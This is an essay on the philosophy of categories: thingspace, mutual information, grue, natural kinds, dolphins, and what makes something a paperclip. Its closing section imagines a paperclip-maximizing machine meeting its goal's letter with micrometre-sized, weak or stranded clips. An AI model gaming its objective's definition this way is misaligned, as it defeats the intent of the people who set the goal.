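Yudkowsky invents the word "wiggin" for a person with green eyes and black hair. Suppose one person in ten has green eyes and three in ten have black hair. If the two properties are independent, 3% of people are wiggins. In that case, knowing that someone is a wiggin lets us infer nothing beyond her eye and hair color, unless wiggins also share another trait, such as a taste for ketchup. But if 6% of people are wiggins, learning that someone has black hair doubles the probability that her eyes are green, from 10% to 20%. Yudkowsky regards coining a word as a promise that it will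 help with inferences of this kind. If it doesn't, he calls the word a lie, or at least an error.

Mutual information measures how much one variable tells us about another. Imagine a variable X with eight equally likely states and a variable Y with four. It takes three yes-or-no questions to find the state of X and two to find the state of Y. But if we know that the two are either both odd or both even, then four questions are enough for the pair, because the answer about X rules out half the states of Y. With H for the number of questions needed (the entropy, in bits), the mutual information is

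I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y) = 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 bit.

This measure is zero when the variables are independent. One advantage it has over distance is that nobody has to decide how many grams count for as much as a centimetre, though somebody still has to choose the properties.

Yudkowsky's rule may be too strict for categories that people set up in order to act on them. An airline needs a term for passengers who have both a ticket and a passport, even if having one doesn't make having the other more likely. Yudkowsky could reply that these passengers share another property: the staff will let them board. That is true, but then any grouping that people act on will satisfy the rule, because we can use it to predict what those people will do.

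### Bleggs and rubes

*Disguised Queries*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, describes a new factory worker who sorts objects from a conveyor belt. Bleggs are blue, egg-shaped and furry, while rubes are red, smooth cubes. Bleggs usually contain vanadium and rubes usually contain palladium, both of which have industrial uses. When a purple egg arrives, a senior colleague tells the worker without hesitation to put it in the blegg bin, because it resembles a blegg in every way except color.

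Suppose the features have these frequencies. Yudkowsky gives only the 98% for vanadium in bleggs, and the other numbers are made up for illustration.

| Feature | Among bleggs | Among rubes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (otherwise red) | 95% | 5% |
| Egg-shaped (otherwise a cube) | 90% | 10% |
| Contains vanadium (otherwise palladium) | 98% | 2% |

Suppose also that the features are independent within each group, so that a red blegg is as likely as a blue one to be egg-shaped. Yudkowsky uses human beings to illustrate this assumption in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*. If we learn that something talks, we should think it much more likely that it wears clothes. But if we already know that it is human, learning that it talks may not make it any more likely that it wears clothes, since a human nudist is as likely to talk as anyone else.

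If 1,000 bleggs and 1,000 rubes come down the belt, the worker can calculate how often each combination of colour and shape contains vanadium. Of the 1,000 bleggs, 950 are blue, and 90% of those, or 855, are egg-shaped. Of the 1,000 rubes, 50 are blue, and 10% of those, or 5, are egg-shaped. Vanadium occurs in 98% of the 855 bleggs and 2% of the 5 rubes, so about 838 of the 860 blue eggs, or 97.4%, contain it. The same calculation gives the other rows.

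| What the worker sees | Bleggs | Rubes | Chance of vanadium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue egg | 855 | 5 | 97.4% |
| Blue cube | 95 | 45 | 67.1% |
| Red egg | 45 | 95 | 32.9% |
| Red cube | 5 | 855 | 2.6% |

Before she looks at an object, the chance that it contains vanadium is 50%. Seeing that it is blue raises the chance to 93.2%, and seeing that it is also egg-shaped raises it to 97.4%. If colour, shape and contents were independent across the belt, the chance would stay at 50%, and only 12.5% of the objects would be blue eggs containing vanadium. The actual share is about 42%, so this combination of properties is a region of unusually high density. The mutual information between colour and shape is about 0.42 bits.

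The worker can predict the contents without remembering how each feature correlates with every other. She uses the features she sees to estimate how likely the object is to be a blegg, then uses that estimate to predict the other features, so the category acts as a latent variable. In *Neural Categories*, Yudkowsky compares two small networks for this task. The first connects each feature to every other, while the second connects each feature only to a central unit for the category. With five features, the first has ten connections and the second has five. With 100 features, the first has 4,950 and the second has 100.

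The shortcut fails where the features are not independent within a category, and Yudkowsky says they usually aren't quite independent. In his story, 95% of purple bleggs contain vanadium, compared with 98% of ordinary ones, so colour helps predict the contents even after the worker knows the object is a blegg. He also imagines that sea-blue objects never glow in the dark, although most bleggs do. Someone who predicts everything from the category would probably miss this unless a colleague collected twenty sea-blue objects and switched off the light.

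About 2% of the objects that look like ordinary bleggs contain palladium. The worker should put these in the rube bin, because the factory wants the objects for their contents. But they glow as often as other bleggs, so she should treat one as a blegg if she wants to predict whether it will glow. Yudkowsky concludes that "Is it a blegg?" stands in for different questions on different occasions. Whether blue eggs usually contain vanadium is a fact about the objects, however we use the word "blegg", but where the word stops applying depends on what the worker needs to know.

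### Odd numbers

Concepts that seem to have clear definitions can still show graded typicality, which people often take as a sign that a concept has no definition. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) repeated two of Rosch's experiments using fruit, vegetables, sports and vehicles, but also four categories that seem clearly defined: odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometrical figures. Participants rated some members of every category as better examples than others, and were quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged. In experiments like these, educated adults rate 400 as a better even number than 798.

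In a third experiment, Armstrong and her colleagues asked new participants outright whether being odd is a matter of degree. The participants judged "odd number" to be well defined, and then gave graded ratings anyway. So typicality ratings alone can't show that a concept lacks a definition.

Armstrong and colleagues outline a dual theory that would explain this, in which a concept has both a core that determines what belongs to it and a procedure for recognising members quickly. The core of "odd number" is not being divisible by two, while familiarity or some other quality may make certain odd numbers easier to recognise. Gold would fit too, since goldsmiths recognised it by its colour and weight, although its atomic number made it gold. But Armstrong and her colleagues doubted that lists of features could describe concepts in general, so the dual theory may not be enough either.

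Their result undermines an inference from typicality, but other evidence for the cluster view does not depend on it. Rosch and Mervis found almost no attributes shared by all members of their broad categories, and the letter strings had no letter in common. The LessWrong article *Concepts Don’t Work That Way* reports that Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg tested membership directly by asking people whether various things belonged to a category, then asking again two weeks later. People changed their answers 22% of the time for borderline cases, such as whether an olive is a fruit or curtains are furniture, but less than 3% of the time for the best examples and clear non-members, so carelessness does not explain the difference. This is better evidence of a blurred boundary than typicality ratings are, though people could also waver about a sharp boundary if they did not know exactly where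 it was.

Yudkowsky can accept the result about odd numbers because his claim concerns clusters that people find by observation, and nobody needs to survey the odd numbers to find out what they have in common. When a reader of *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* suggested that he make an exception for mathematics, another replied that the essay already did so by discussing only empirical clusters.

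### Old ideas and missing causes

Some readers complained that thingspace restates older philosophy in new words. Philosophers had worked on vagueness and cluster concepts since the mid-twentieth century, and these critics thought the geometry added little because Yudkowsky drew only qualitative conclusions from it. They also thought he was unfair to Aristotle. Yudkowsky's example of the "Aristotelian" view is an argument that Fred is not human because humans have ten fingers and Fred has nine. Aristotle could have answered that having ten fingers is not essential to being human.

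Other readers defended the essay as a clear introduction for people who did not know that literature. Both sides may be right, since the idea is not new but that does not make it wrong. The point about Aristotle is more substantial, because a dense cluster can also have an essence. Gold's properties cluster tightly, and every gold atom has 79 protons. Thingspace explains how a category can be useful without a definition, but it can't establish that any particular category lacks one.

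A bare cluster also differs from Boyd's kind of cluster, which needs a causal mechanism to hold it together. Yudkowsky's test for a useful word requires only that the properties occur together more often than they would by chance. The factory story doesn't explain why blue eggs contain vanadium. The vanadium might stain the surface blue, or a separate paint shop might just happen to use blue for bleggs and red for rubes. The worker would see the same frequencies either way.

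If the blue comes from a paint shop that starts choosing colours at random, a blue cube is no longer more likely than a red one to be a blegg. The worker's old table still gives a blue cube a 67% chance of containing vanadium, but the true figure has dropped to about 12%, the rate for cubes of any colour. If vanadium causes the blue, the paint shop's new policy doesn't change the correlation. Slater would not insist that she identify the mechanism, but he would want the cluster to survive the changes that matter to her work. She cannot tell from past frequencies alone whether it will.

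## Does similarity lie in the world or in the choice of features?

Before the factory worker could find any clusters, somebody had to decide to record colour, shape and contents rather than weight or time of arrival. Thingspace avoids this decision by having a dimension for every property, which is possible only because it is hypothetical. Anyone who measures real things has to pick some properties and units, and these choices can change which things come out as similar.

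A zoologist describes a dolphin, a salmon and a cow by their body temperature in degrees Celsius and the percentage of their lives they spend in water. This gives roughly (37, 100) for the dolphin, (10, 100) for the salmon and (39, 0) for the cow. The straight-line distance from the dolphin is 27 units to the salmon and about 100 to the cow. If she writes the time in water as a fraction instead of a percentage, which changes nothing about the animals, the dolphin is still 27 units from the salmon but only 2.2 from the cow.

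### The ugly duckling

Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that counting the properties two things share can't measure their similarity if every property counts equally, even though counting would avoid the problem of units. He called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by such a count an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

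For three animals, the proof is by counting. Each animal is either in a grouping or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible groupings, and each grouping matches some property.

| Grouping | A property that only these animals have |
|---|---|
| None of them | Has feathers |
| Salmon | Has gills |
| Dolphin | Has a blowhole |
| Cow | Has hooves |
| Salmon and dolphin | Has fins |
| Salmon and cow | Has no blowhole |
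| Dolphin and cow | Is warm-blooded |
| All three | Has a backbone |

Exactly two groupings contain both the dolphin and the cow, one with the salmon and one without it. The other two pairs also share exactly two groupings each. With n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² groupings, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out.

An obvious response is to deny that "has no blowhole" is a real property. The philosopher David Armstrong rejected negative and "either-or" properties, though he accepted that two properties of the same thing can combine into a third. Ben Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, argues that these rules exclude too much. Being warm-blooded is logically equivalent to being either warm-blooded or both warm-blooded and finned. If "warm-blooded" and "warm-blooded and finned" are both properties, then "warm-blooded" is itself an either-or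 property, which Armstrong's rules exclude. Blumson uses John Bacon's proof that under these rules each thing has at most one property. Any two different things then share no properties, so all pairs are again equally similar.

Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties but give them different weights. Suppose that being warm-blooded has a weight of 5 and every other property in the table has a weight of 1. The dolphin and the cow then share 6 of the 10 units of weight that belong to either of them, while the dolphin and the salmon share 2 of 10. If having fins has the weight of 5 instead, the two figures swap. Weights therefore make some pairs more similar than others, but something has to determine the weights. Blumson notes that Nelson Goodman took them to reflect what matters to people, while David Lewis took them to reflect an objective naturalness.

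### Grue

Goodman found a similar problem with predictions. His invented word "grue" applies to an object if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or it is blue and nobody has. The lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* present grue as a counterexample to the rule that the instances of a generalisation confirm it.

1. Every emerald that anyone has observed so far is green.
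2. People observed all of those emeralds before now, so every one of them is also grue.
3. If instances confirm a generalisation, the evidence confirms "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green".
4. But nobody has observed the next emerald yet. If it is grue, it is blue.

Probability theory doesn't remove the difficulty. Let E be the evidence that every emerald observed so far was green. Then

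P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = [P(E | all green) / P(E | all grue)] × [P(all green) / P(all grue)].

Both hypotheses imply E, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. A jeweller who starts out thinking "all green" is a thousand times more likely will still think so after seeing a million emeralds, but that preference comes from her prior odds.

Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems artificial depends on which words we start with. To us it may seem artificial because its definition mentions green, blue and a time. Goodman also defined "bleen" as blue if observed before now and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue if observed before now and bleen otherwise, and would think our word the artificial one. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of one kind of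 relativity and offers a single theorem to cover both.

According to *Counterfactuals and Grue*, one popular reply is that if nobody had observed a green emerald, it would still have been green but would not have been grue. This seems true only to people who already expect unobserved emeralds to be green. Anyone who believed that all emeralds are grue would say that this one would have been blue if unobserved.

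The philosopher John D. Norton objects that the symmetry between the two vocabularies holds only in contrived cases. Green and blue light have different wavelengths, so a physicist who expects emeralds to stay grue must expect unobserved ones to reflect light differently. To restore the symmetry, she would have to rewrite the rest of physics in grue-like terms. Norton argues that the two sentences about emeralds would then describe the same physical facts, so no evidence could favour one over the other. His objection gives us a good reason to prefer "green", given everything else we know. But scientists learned everything else by generalising with ordinary predicates, so the objection supports those predicates as a group without showing why people were entitled to start with them.

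### Putnam's shuffle and Lewis's natural properties

Lewis thought that the world itself makes some properties more natural than others. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that green is more natural than grue, whatever language anyone speaks, and he used the same idea to answer one of Putnam's arguments about reference.

Putnam's Twin Earth story suggested that contact with samples helps fix what a word refers to. Putnam later argued that nothing fixes a word's reference uniquely. Suppose the salmon, the dolphin and the cow are called Sal, Dot and Clover, and an interpreter shifts the reference of every word by one animal, so that "Sal" refers to the dolphin, "Dot" to the cow and "Clover" to the salmon.

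| Word | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Sal | The salmon | The dolphin |
| Dot | The dolphin | The cow |
| Clover | The cow | The salmon |
| Has fins | The salmon and the dolphin | The dolphin and the cow |

"Dot has fins" is true on the usual interpretation, because "Dot" refers to the dolphin and the dolphin has fins. It is also true on the shifted interpretation, because "Dot" refers to the cow and "has fins" applies to the cow. "Clover has fins" is false on both. If we shuffle all the objects in the world and adjust what every word refers to accordingly, every sentence keeps its truth value. So even a complete list of true sentences would not determine what the words refer to.

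Putnam argued that we can't settle what "dolphin" refers to by adding that it refers to whatever causes people to say it. This is just one more sentence on the list, and the interpreter can reinterpret "causes" and "refers" too.

Lewis replied that the extra constraint can be naturalness rather than a sentence. In his view, some groupings are more natural than others, and a word refers to the most natural grouping that fits well with how people use it. With only three animals, the shifted groupings are still fairly simple. But a shuffle of the whole world might make "has fins" cover a jumble of teapots, clouds and left shoes, which is a poor candidate for the meaning of any word.

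This would give words definite reference without help from the speaker's description, but it depends on a ranking of naturalness that nobody can work out in practice. Lewis counts the properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, as perfectly natural, and ranks other properties as less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. Blumson points out that ordinary objects do not usually resemble one another in such fundamental respects. A definition of "dolphin" in terms of particles would be very long, and it is hard to tell how much longer one for "dolphin or large tuna" would be. Lewis also assumes that words tend to refer to natural groupings, and critics can reasonably ask why they should.

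### Evolution and purposes

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine attributed our preference for "green" to an inborn sense of which things are similar. He argued that a child could not learn "yellow" from a few samples without it. Natural selection shaped this sense, because animals that generalised in the wrong way were more likely to die before reproducing.

Like Goodman's point that people have kept the categories that worked, this explanation accounts only for past success. Natural selection could not have removed creatures disposed to expect that emeralds will be blue from tomorrow onwards. Quine was also using biology, which rests on induction, to explain the success of induction. He accepted this because he thought philosophers have no standpoint outside science. He also thought science could correct our inborn sense of similarity. For example, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary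 mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists have good reasons to class it with the kangaroo.

On the pragmatic view, people choose the dimensions of similarity to suit their purposes. A sailor who wants to know what he might see from the deck can sensibly group dolphins with salmon, while a vet treating a dolphin with a fever will group it with cows. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* describes a case in which ordinary speakers use a dimension that biologists ignore. Dolphins and porpoises are toothed whales, so contrasting them with all the other whales makes no biological sense. In everyday speech they don't count as whales, probably because they are too small.

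Like Dupré's promiscuous realism, this view seems to allow a great many categories. Some people have concluded that we may define a word however we like if we value the result, just as diplomats may choose where to draw a border.

### Davis on what a purpose can choose

Zack M. Davis, a writer on LessWrong, has argued against that conclusion since 2019. He agrees that a person's purposes may determine the subspace, meaning the dimensions that the person attends to, but he argues that the clusters within it depend on how things are actually distributed. Dolphins can therefore belong to a cluster of swimming animals in one subspace and a cluster of mammals in another, and *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* accepts both category systems as legitimate. But a zoologist who is interested in blood temperature, milk and bones can't group dolphins with salmon just because she wants to.

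Davis (2021), in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, makes this precise with a measure of prediction error. Someone guesses an unknown number, and the penalty is the square of the distance between the guess and the truth. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 8, the best guess is 4.5 and the average penalty is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the average penalty only to 5, while learning whether it is in the lower or upper half reduces it to 1.25. Both answers carry one bit of information, because each rules out four of the eight numbers, but the second is much more useful for guessing close to the truth.

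Davis then returns to the factory example, scoring each object from 0 to 7 for how blue and how egg-shaped it is, and 1 or 0 for vanadium. Without any information about an object, a machine's average squared error is 13.63. A message that classes the object as a blegg, a rube or something else reduces this to 1.38. Davis also draws a crooked boundary that groups some rube-like objects with the bleggs, and these categories reduce the error only to 4.12. If colour doesn't matter to the factory's work and that dimension is dropped, the three figures become 6.94, 0.69 and 1.81, so the ordinary categories still give a smaller error than the crooked ones.

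However, squared error is itself a choice. Suppose the numbers 1 to 8 are house numbers on a street, with the odd numbers on one side and the even numbers on the other. The best grouping for a postman then depends on which mistakes slow him down.

| What counts as a mistake | Average penalty with no information | Told odd or even | Told lower or upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance along the street | 5.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
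| Distance along the street | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Any wrong house (1 if wrong, 0 if right) | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The wrong side of the street (1 if wrong, 0 if right) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Replacing the squared distance with the plain distance leaves the winner unchanged, so the result depends little on the squaring and almost entirely on the decision to care about distance. When only the side of the street matters, odd and even is the perfect grouping and the two halves are useless. Davis concedes much of this, saying in the essay that the measure is his choice and may depend on a person's values, and in the discussion below it that squared error is standard but ad hoc.

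His main claim holds in a conditional form. Given what a person wants to predict and how bad each kind of mistake would be, the world determines which groupings predict well. The postman can choose to care about distance, but that choice doesn't make odd and even a good guide to it.

Someone could still invent a penalty to suit a favourite category, and Davis asks where such a preference would come from. In his example, the engineer who programs the sorting machine secretly owns a share of the supplier, which earns $2 for every object the machine calls a blegg and $1 for every rube. If the engineer scores each set of categories by its squared error minus the supplier's revenue in cents, with lower scores better, the set rigged to favour the supplier wins by −151.57 to −142.62. The engineer wants the machine's message to make other people pay, not to predict anything about revenue, and Davis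 calls that deception.

One reader objected that nobody is deceived if the engineer announces his new boundary, because everyone can then work out how many rubes to expect among the "bleggs". Davis replied that people can also allow for a liar who lies at a known rate, and that the messages carry the same information in both cases. Davis's reply shows that the redrawn category is less informative, but not that openly changing a definition is lying.

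### Dolphins and their ancestors

Dolphins resemble fish in having fins and a streamlined body. In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, Davis argues that they resemble other mammals in many more ways, including warm blood, eyelids, live birth and milk. He explains that an animal's genes affect all its features, and dolphins inherited theirs from ancestors they share with other mammals. Life in water made dolphins and fish alike only in features that help an animal live there. Someone who classes dolphins with mammals can therefore make successful guesses about features that nobody considered when creating the category.

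Aristotle separated whales and dolphins from fish in the fourth century BCE, more than two thousand years before Darwin. This is some evidence that a careful observer can find the larger set of similarities without a theory of descent.

Ancestry alone does not settle which animals belong in a category. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in 2021 that if "fish" had to cover all the descendants of a common ancestor, then mammals, including dolphins, would be fish. Davis answers that a category may leave out a branch of a family that has become very different, as land animals did. That is sensible, but it again requires a judgement about which differences matter. A reader of Davis's essay remarked that other people will sometimes care about different regularities.

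Another problem with saying that dolphins are like mammals on more dimensions is that anyone can add dimensions on which dolphins are like fish, such as "gets wet" and "leaves no footprints". Watanabe showed that any two distinct things share the same number of properties if all properties count equally, so the argument needs a reason to discount these additions.

### Independence before features

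John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, offered such a reason in his discussion with Davis. He argued that thingspace is only a metaphor, because no axes exist in advance and finding the right features is most of the problem. He suggested that the metaphor stands for conditional independence. Individual trees resemble one another, so observing one tells us something about the next. The concept "tree" stands for a summary of what trees have in common, and someone who knew the whole summary would learn nothing more about one tree by observing another. Wentworth later developed this idea into the theory of natural latents.

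The same test applies to dolphins. Imagine a bay with 90 salmon and 10 dolphins. Ten per cent of these swimmers are warm-blooded and ten per cent suckle their young. If the two features were independent among swimmers, about 1% of the animals would have both, but 10% do. Knowing that an animal swims doesn't explain this strong connection, but dividing the swimmers into salmon and dolphins does. "Gets wet" adds nothing once we know that the animal swims. As with mutual information, the choice of units makes no difference.

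Davis asked where the features come from, and whether an AI that starts with raw camera pixels could find them by looking for transformations of the pixels that reveal conditional independence. Wentworth answered "Roughly speaking, yes", and said that the AI could then look for higher-level features in the same way. Another participant suspected that people are also born with rules about what sorts of features to look for, in which case Quine's inborn sense of similarity would matter too.

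But independence can also depend on how someone describes the data. Suppose that two sensors in different rooms each go off on 10% of days, independently. If an observer records only "sensor A went off" and "exactly one sensor went off", both are true on 9% of days, compared with 1.8% if the two statements were independent. The observer might invent a hidden category to explain a connection that his description created. Wentworth's approach therefore needs a way to divide the world into separate pieces before looking for patterns among them. That is still a choice, but it seems easier to defend than a choice of features, because the sensors are in different rooms however the observer describes their signals.

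## What kind of category is "paperclip"?

Someone who sorts a stationery drawer by material will put the steel paperclips with the staples and the plastic ones with the ruler. To put all the paperclips in one pile, she has to sort by something else. Steel, plastic and brass clips have nothing in common that corresponds to the 79 protons in every gold atom, so an essentialist won't find a shared inner structure.

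Paperclips are artifacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard definition, on which an artifact is something that somebody intentionally makes for a purpose by modifying some material. The shavings on a woodcarver's floor aren't artifacts, because the carver wasn't trying to produce them, and neither is a stick thrown for a dog, because nobody has modified it.

A category of artifacts can support induction. Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in *Natural Kinds* (2024), notes that many philosophers allow for natural kinds of artifacts, such as hand axes and canoes. He also distinguishes conventional categories from arbitrary ones. For example, convention determines who counts as married, yet in many societies married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy and political views.

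Paperclips do moderately well by this standard. Someone who has examined one box of steel clips can predict that the clips in the next box will stick to a magnet, weigh about a gram each and snap if bent back and forth enough times. Boyd could even name a mechanism that keeps clips alike, since manufacturers copy the designs that sell. But few of these predictions hold for plastic clips, and a loose cluster doesn't settle which odd objects belong. Philosophers and psychologists have looked for a more definite criterion in an artifact's shape, its function, its maker's intention or the history of copying behind it.

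### Shape, function, intention and copying

Shape is the easiest of these to check. Most paperclips are double loops of wire, and a machine could recognise the loops without knowing anything about offices. But some clips are shaped like triangles, hearts or owls, and people call those paperclips without hesitation too.

A definition based on function covers those too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes functional kinds, whose members belong together because of what they do. A knife, for example, can be a sharp stone, a piece of glass or a steel blade. But defining paperclips by function alone also includes bulldog clips, as the warehouse worker's definition did.

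An artifact may be able to do things its maker didn't intend. Kelemen and Carey (2007) treat the function the designer intended as the artifact's essence, which determines its kind and its surface properties. The psychologist Paul Bloom had argued in 1996 for a broader view, on which a chair is something that somebody intended to be a chair and successfully made as one. People can't see intentions, so they infer them from an object's appearance and likely use.

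The philosopher Amie Thomasson gave a similar account in 2003, with conditions that we can state for paperclips as follows.

1. Somebody intended to make a paperclip and largely succeeded.
2. That person had a substantive concept of what paperclips are like. If people had made paperclips before, the concept largely matched that of some group of those makers.
3. She tried to realise the concept by giving the object the relevant features.

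For Thomasson, the relevant features can include shape and norms about how to treat the thing, as well as function. For example, people normally throw away a paper towel after wiping up a spill but rinse out a sponge. Similarly, they put a used paperclip back in the drawer but throw away a used staple.

Ruth Millikan's account (1984) relies mainly on history. An artifact's proper function, what it is supposed to do, is the effect for which people copied earlier artifacts of its kind. Manufacturers copy paperclips because earlier ones held paper, so holding paper is the proper function of today's clips, while pressing a reset button is only something people use them for. The first paperclip wasn't copied from an earlier one, but Millikan holds that a new device gets its function from its inventor's intention, even if the device doesn't work.

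Crawford Elder also emphasises copying. His "copied kinds" combine a distinctive shape, a proper function and a historically proper placement relative to other things. Cats' whiskers qualify, and so do floor lamps, which people copy from household to household because they give light in the right place. Elder argues that the history of copying guides the artisan's work largely independently of what the artisan wants ("it shapes his shaping"), so we discover artifact kinds rather than invent them. He admits that neckties don't qualify, because they seem to have no proper function. Thomasson denies that a category must be independent of human minds to be real.

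### What people judge

Psychologists have tested some of these ideas by asking people whether unusual or altered objects still belong to their categories. Frank Keil (1989) told children stories in which doctors transformed animals and household objects. JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences* gives a laboratory protocol based on his study. In one story, the doctors shave a raccoon, dye its fur black, bleach a white stripe down its back and implant a sac of something smelly. In another, they saw the handle and spout off a coffeepot, seal it, cut a window in it and fill it with bird food. The children see pictures from before and after, decide what the thing is now, and explain why. Two people score each answer from 1 (the thing has changed kind) to 3 (it has not).

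Five-year-olds usually either think that the raccoon has become a skunk or can't decide, and older children increasingly insist that it is still a raccoon. But children aged five, seven and nine typically judge that the coffeepot has become a birdfeeder.

Children therefore seem to think that animals, unlike coffeepots, have something inside that survives the surgery. But we can't tell from the stories what makes something a coffeepot, because the doctors deliberately change both its shape and its use. A child would answer "birdfeeder" whether they sorted by shape, by function or by the latest maker's intention.

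Gutheil and colleagues (2004) came closer to separating these possibilities by asking children about an envelope that someone had cut into pieces (summarised in Girgis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *To Be or Not to Be*). Four- and five-year-olds thought it was no longer an envelope, since nobody could use it as one. Six- and seven-year-olds thought it still was, because somebody had made it to be one. Girgis and colleagues also cite evidence that, from about age four, children are more likely to name a new object as an artifact if somebody made it on purpose than if it came about by accident.

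Their own two studies, with 189 children and adults, complicate the contrast between artifacts and natural kinds. In one, participants saw pictures of things cut into three or crushed with a hammer, including a pencil, a ball, a cactus, an apple and some bread, and decided whether each was still what it had been. Participants judged foods differently from non-foods, and the older ones also distinguished processed foods from natural ones. Bread has a maker and a purpose, just as a pencil does, so knowing that something is an artifact is not enough to predict how people will classify it.

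In *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?* (1989), Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson directly tested whether having the right function is enough to place an object in a category. They used 12 everyday categories. One group of people described each category's function in enough detail to distinguish it from similar categories, and another group checked that the category could be named from the description. Malt and Johnson then kept the function and changed the physical features. The item for "sweater" was made of rubber, had buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves, and kept the arms and upper body warm when worn over a shirt. Forty participants rated whether such items belonged to their categories, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), with 4 for "can't decide". Ordinary items averaged 6.58 and the altered ones 4.35. Seven of the 12 altered items scored above the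 midpoint and five below it, so having the right function was not always enough.

In a second experiment, with 56 participants, Malt and Johnson kept the normal appearance and changed the function. One item was wedge-shaped, with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides. In one version, it carried people over water, as boats do. Items with their normal function, like this one, had an average rating of 6.54, and the other versions had lower ratings.

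| Change of function | What the boat-shaped thing is for | Mean rating over 12 categories | Categories above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | Holding criminals or exiles offshore | 5.17 | 11 |
| Bizarre | Sheltering and transporting marine animals on their return to the wild | 4.67 | 9 |
| Normal function ruled out | Collecting sterile samples, with nobody ever allowed on board | 4.14 | 7 |

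Malt and Johnson concluded that the usual function is neither necessary nor sufficient. They argue that describing a boat's function more broadly, as carrying things of any sort on water, would not distinguish boats from other things, because rafts and life preservers do that too. But the evidence that function is unnecessary is weaker than the count of seven suggests. An average of 4.14 is very close to "can't decide", and an average near the middle could also come from participants who disagreed sharply.

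These results count against function alone, but they are compatible with Bloom's view. A wedge-shaped object with a sail and an anchor looks like something its maker intended as a boat, whatever she planned to put in it, and a rubber garment with gloves doesn't look like an attempt at a sweater.

Function does guide naming when people can see how an object's structure produces that function. *Two-Year-Olds Will Name Artifacts By Their Functions* describes three studies in which 112 children learned names for new objects whose workings were plain from their parts. The children extended the names to other objects with the same function, even when they had to discover the function themselves. A paperclip is such an object, since anyone who slides paper between the loops can see how it grips.

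Deciding what something is for is a different task from deciding what it is. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) found that people use different information for the two tasks throughout development. An adult can agree that a hairpin is now for holding receipts together and still call it a hairpin.

### Hard cases

We can turn each idea into a test. An object passes the shape test if it is shaped like an ordinary clip, whatever its size, and the function test if it can hold a few sheets together and release them undamaged. The intention test is Thomasson's. The copying test, based on Millikan, requires the object to descend from earlier clips through copying that continued because clips hold paper.

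| Object | Shape | Function | Maker's intention | History of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel clip in a stationery drawer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clip too weak to hold paper | Yes | No | Doubtful | Yes, but it malfunctions |
| Clip-shaped wire formed by accident | Yes | Yes, if it is springy enough | No | No |
| Clip a micrometre long | Yes | No | Only if the makers' concept leaves size open | No, if the copying no longer depends on holding paper |
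| Hairpin used on paper | No | Yes | No | No |
| Giant sculpture of a clip | Yes | No | No, if the artist meant only to depict a clip | No |
| Clip on a planet without paper | Yes | Yes, it would hold paper if there were any | Yes, if its maker had the right concept | Yes for Millikan, doubtful for Elder |

The weak clip is a doubtful case under the intention test because its maker got the shape right but not the grip. Thomasson requires only that the intention largely succeed, and people may disagree about whether it did here. If the maker knew from the start that the wire was too soft, we might also doubt that she was trying to make a paperclip. Millikan's answer is simpler: an artifact keeps its proper function even when damage or an unfavourable environment prevents it from performing that function. A weak clip from an ordinary production line is therefore still a paperclip, though a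 bad one.

The accidental wire resembles an example from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. If a cosmic ray hit some scrap metal and turned it red with white lettering, it would not have created a stop sign, because nobody intended one. This seems right for stop signs, which depend on laws and conventions, but it is less obvious for objects that work without them. People who keep walking from the kitchen to the vegetable garden may wear a path without meaning to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the point of calling a planned path an artifact but not an identical unplanned one. Similarly, a clerk who found the accidental wire on the floor would use it as a paperclip without noticing any difference.

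A clip one micrometre long, about a hundredth of the thickness of a sheet of office paper, has the shape of a paperclip, but nobody could use it. A machine that mass-produced such clips might copy earlier ones faithfully, but it would do so because they add to its count, not because they hold paper. On Millikan's account, the clips would then have lost the proper function of their ancestors.

The function and shape tests give opposite answers for both the hairpin and the sculpture. On Karen Neander's theory of function, someone who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function. That does not make the heel a hammer, and most people would probably treat the hairpin the same way. The sculpture has the right shape, but its artist copied it because people would recognise it. If she sincerely set out to make the world's largest paperclip, Thomasson would have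 to decide whether the artist's concept of a paperclip still largely matched that of ordinary makers.

Millikan can count the planet without paper as one of those unfavourable environments. The case is harder for Elder because he requires proper placement. A floor lamp belongs near furniture, and a paperclip presumably belongs near paper.

A clip from the stationery drawer passes all four tests, so nobody in an office needs to choose between them. The choice matters a great deal for a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can. If an ordinary clip is 30 millimetres long and weighs a gram, a tonne of steel yields a million of them. Shrinking every dimension by a factor of 30,000 gives a clip one micrometre long and divides its mass by 30,000³, or 27 million million. The same tonne would then yield 27 billion billion clips. The machine could also save steel by using thinner, weaker wire,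 and save transport by leaving the clips on whatever planet had the metal. It might well therefore produce three of the six hard cases in bulk, depending on which test its goal contains.

### Practices or a stipulated shape

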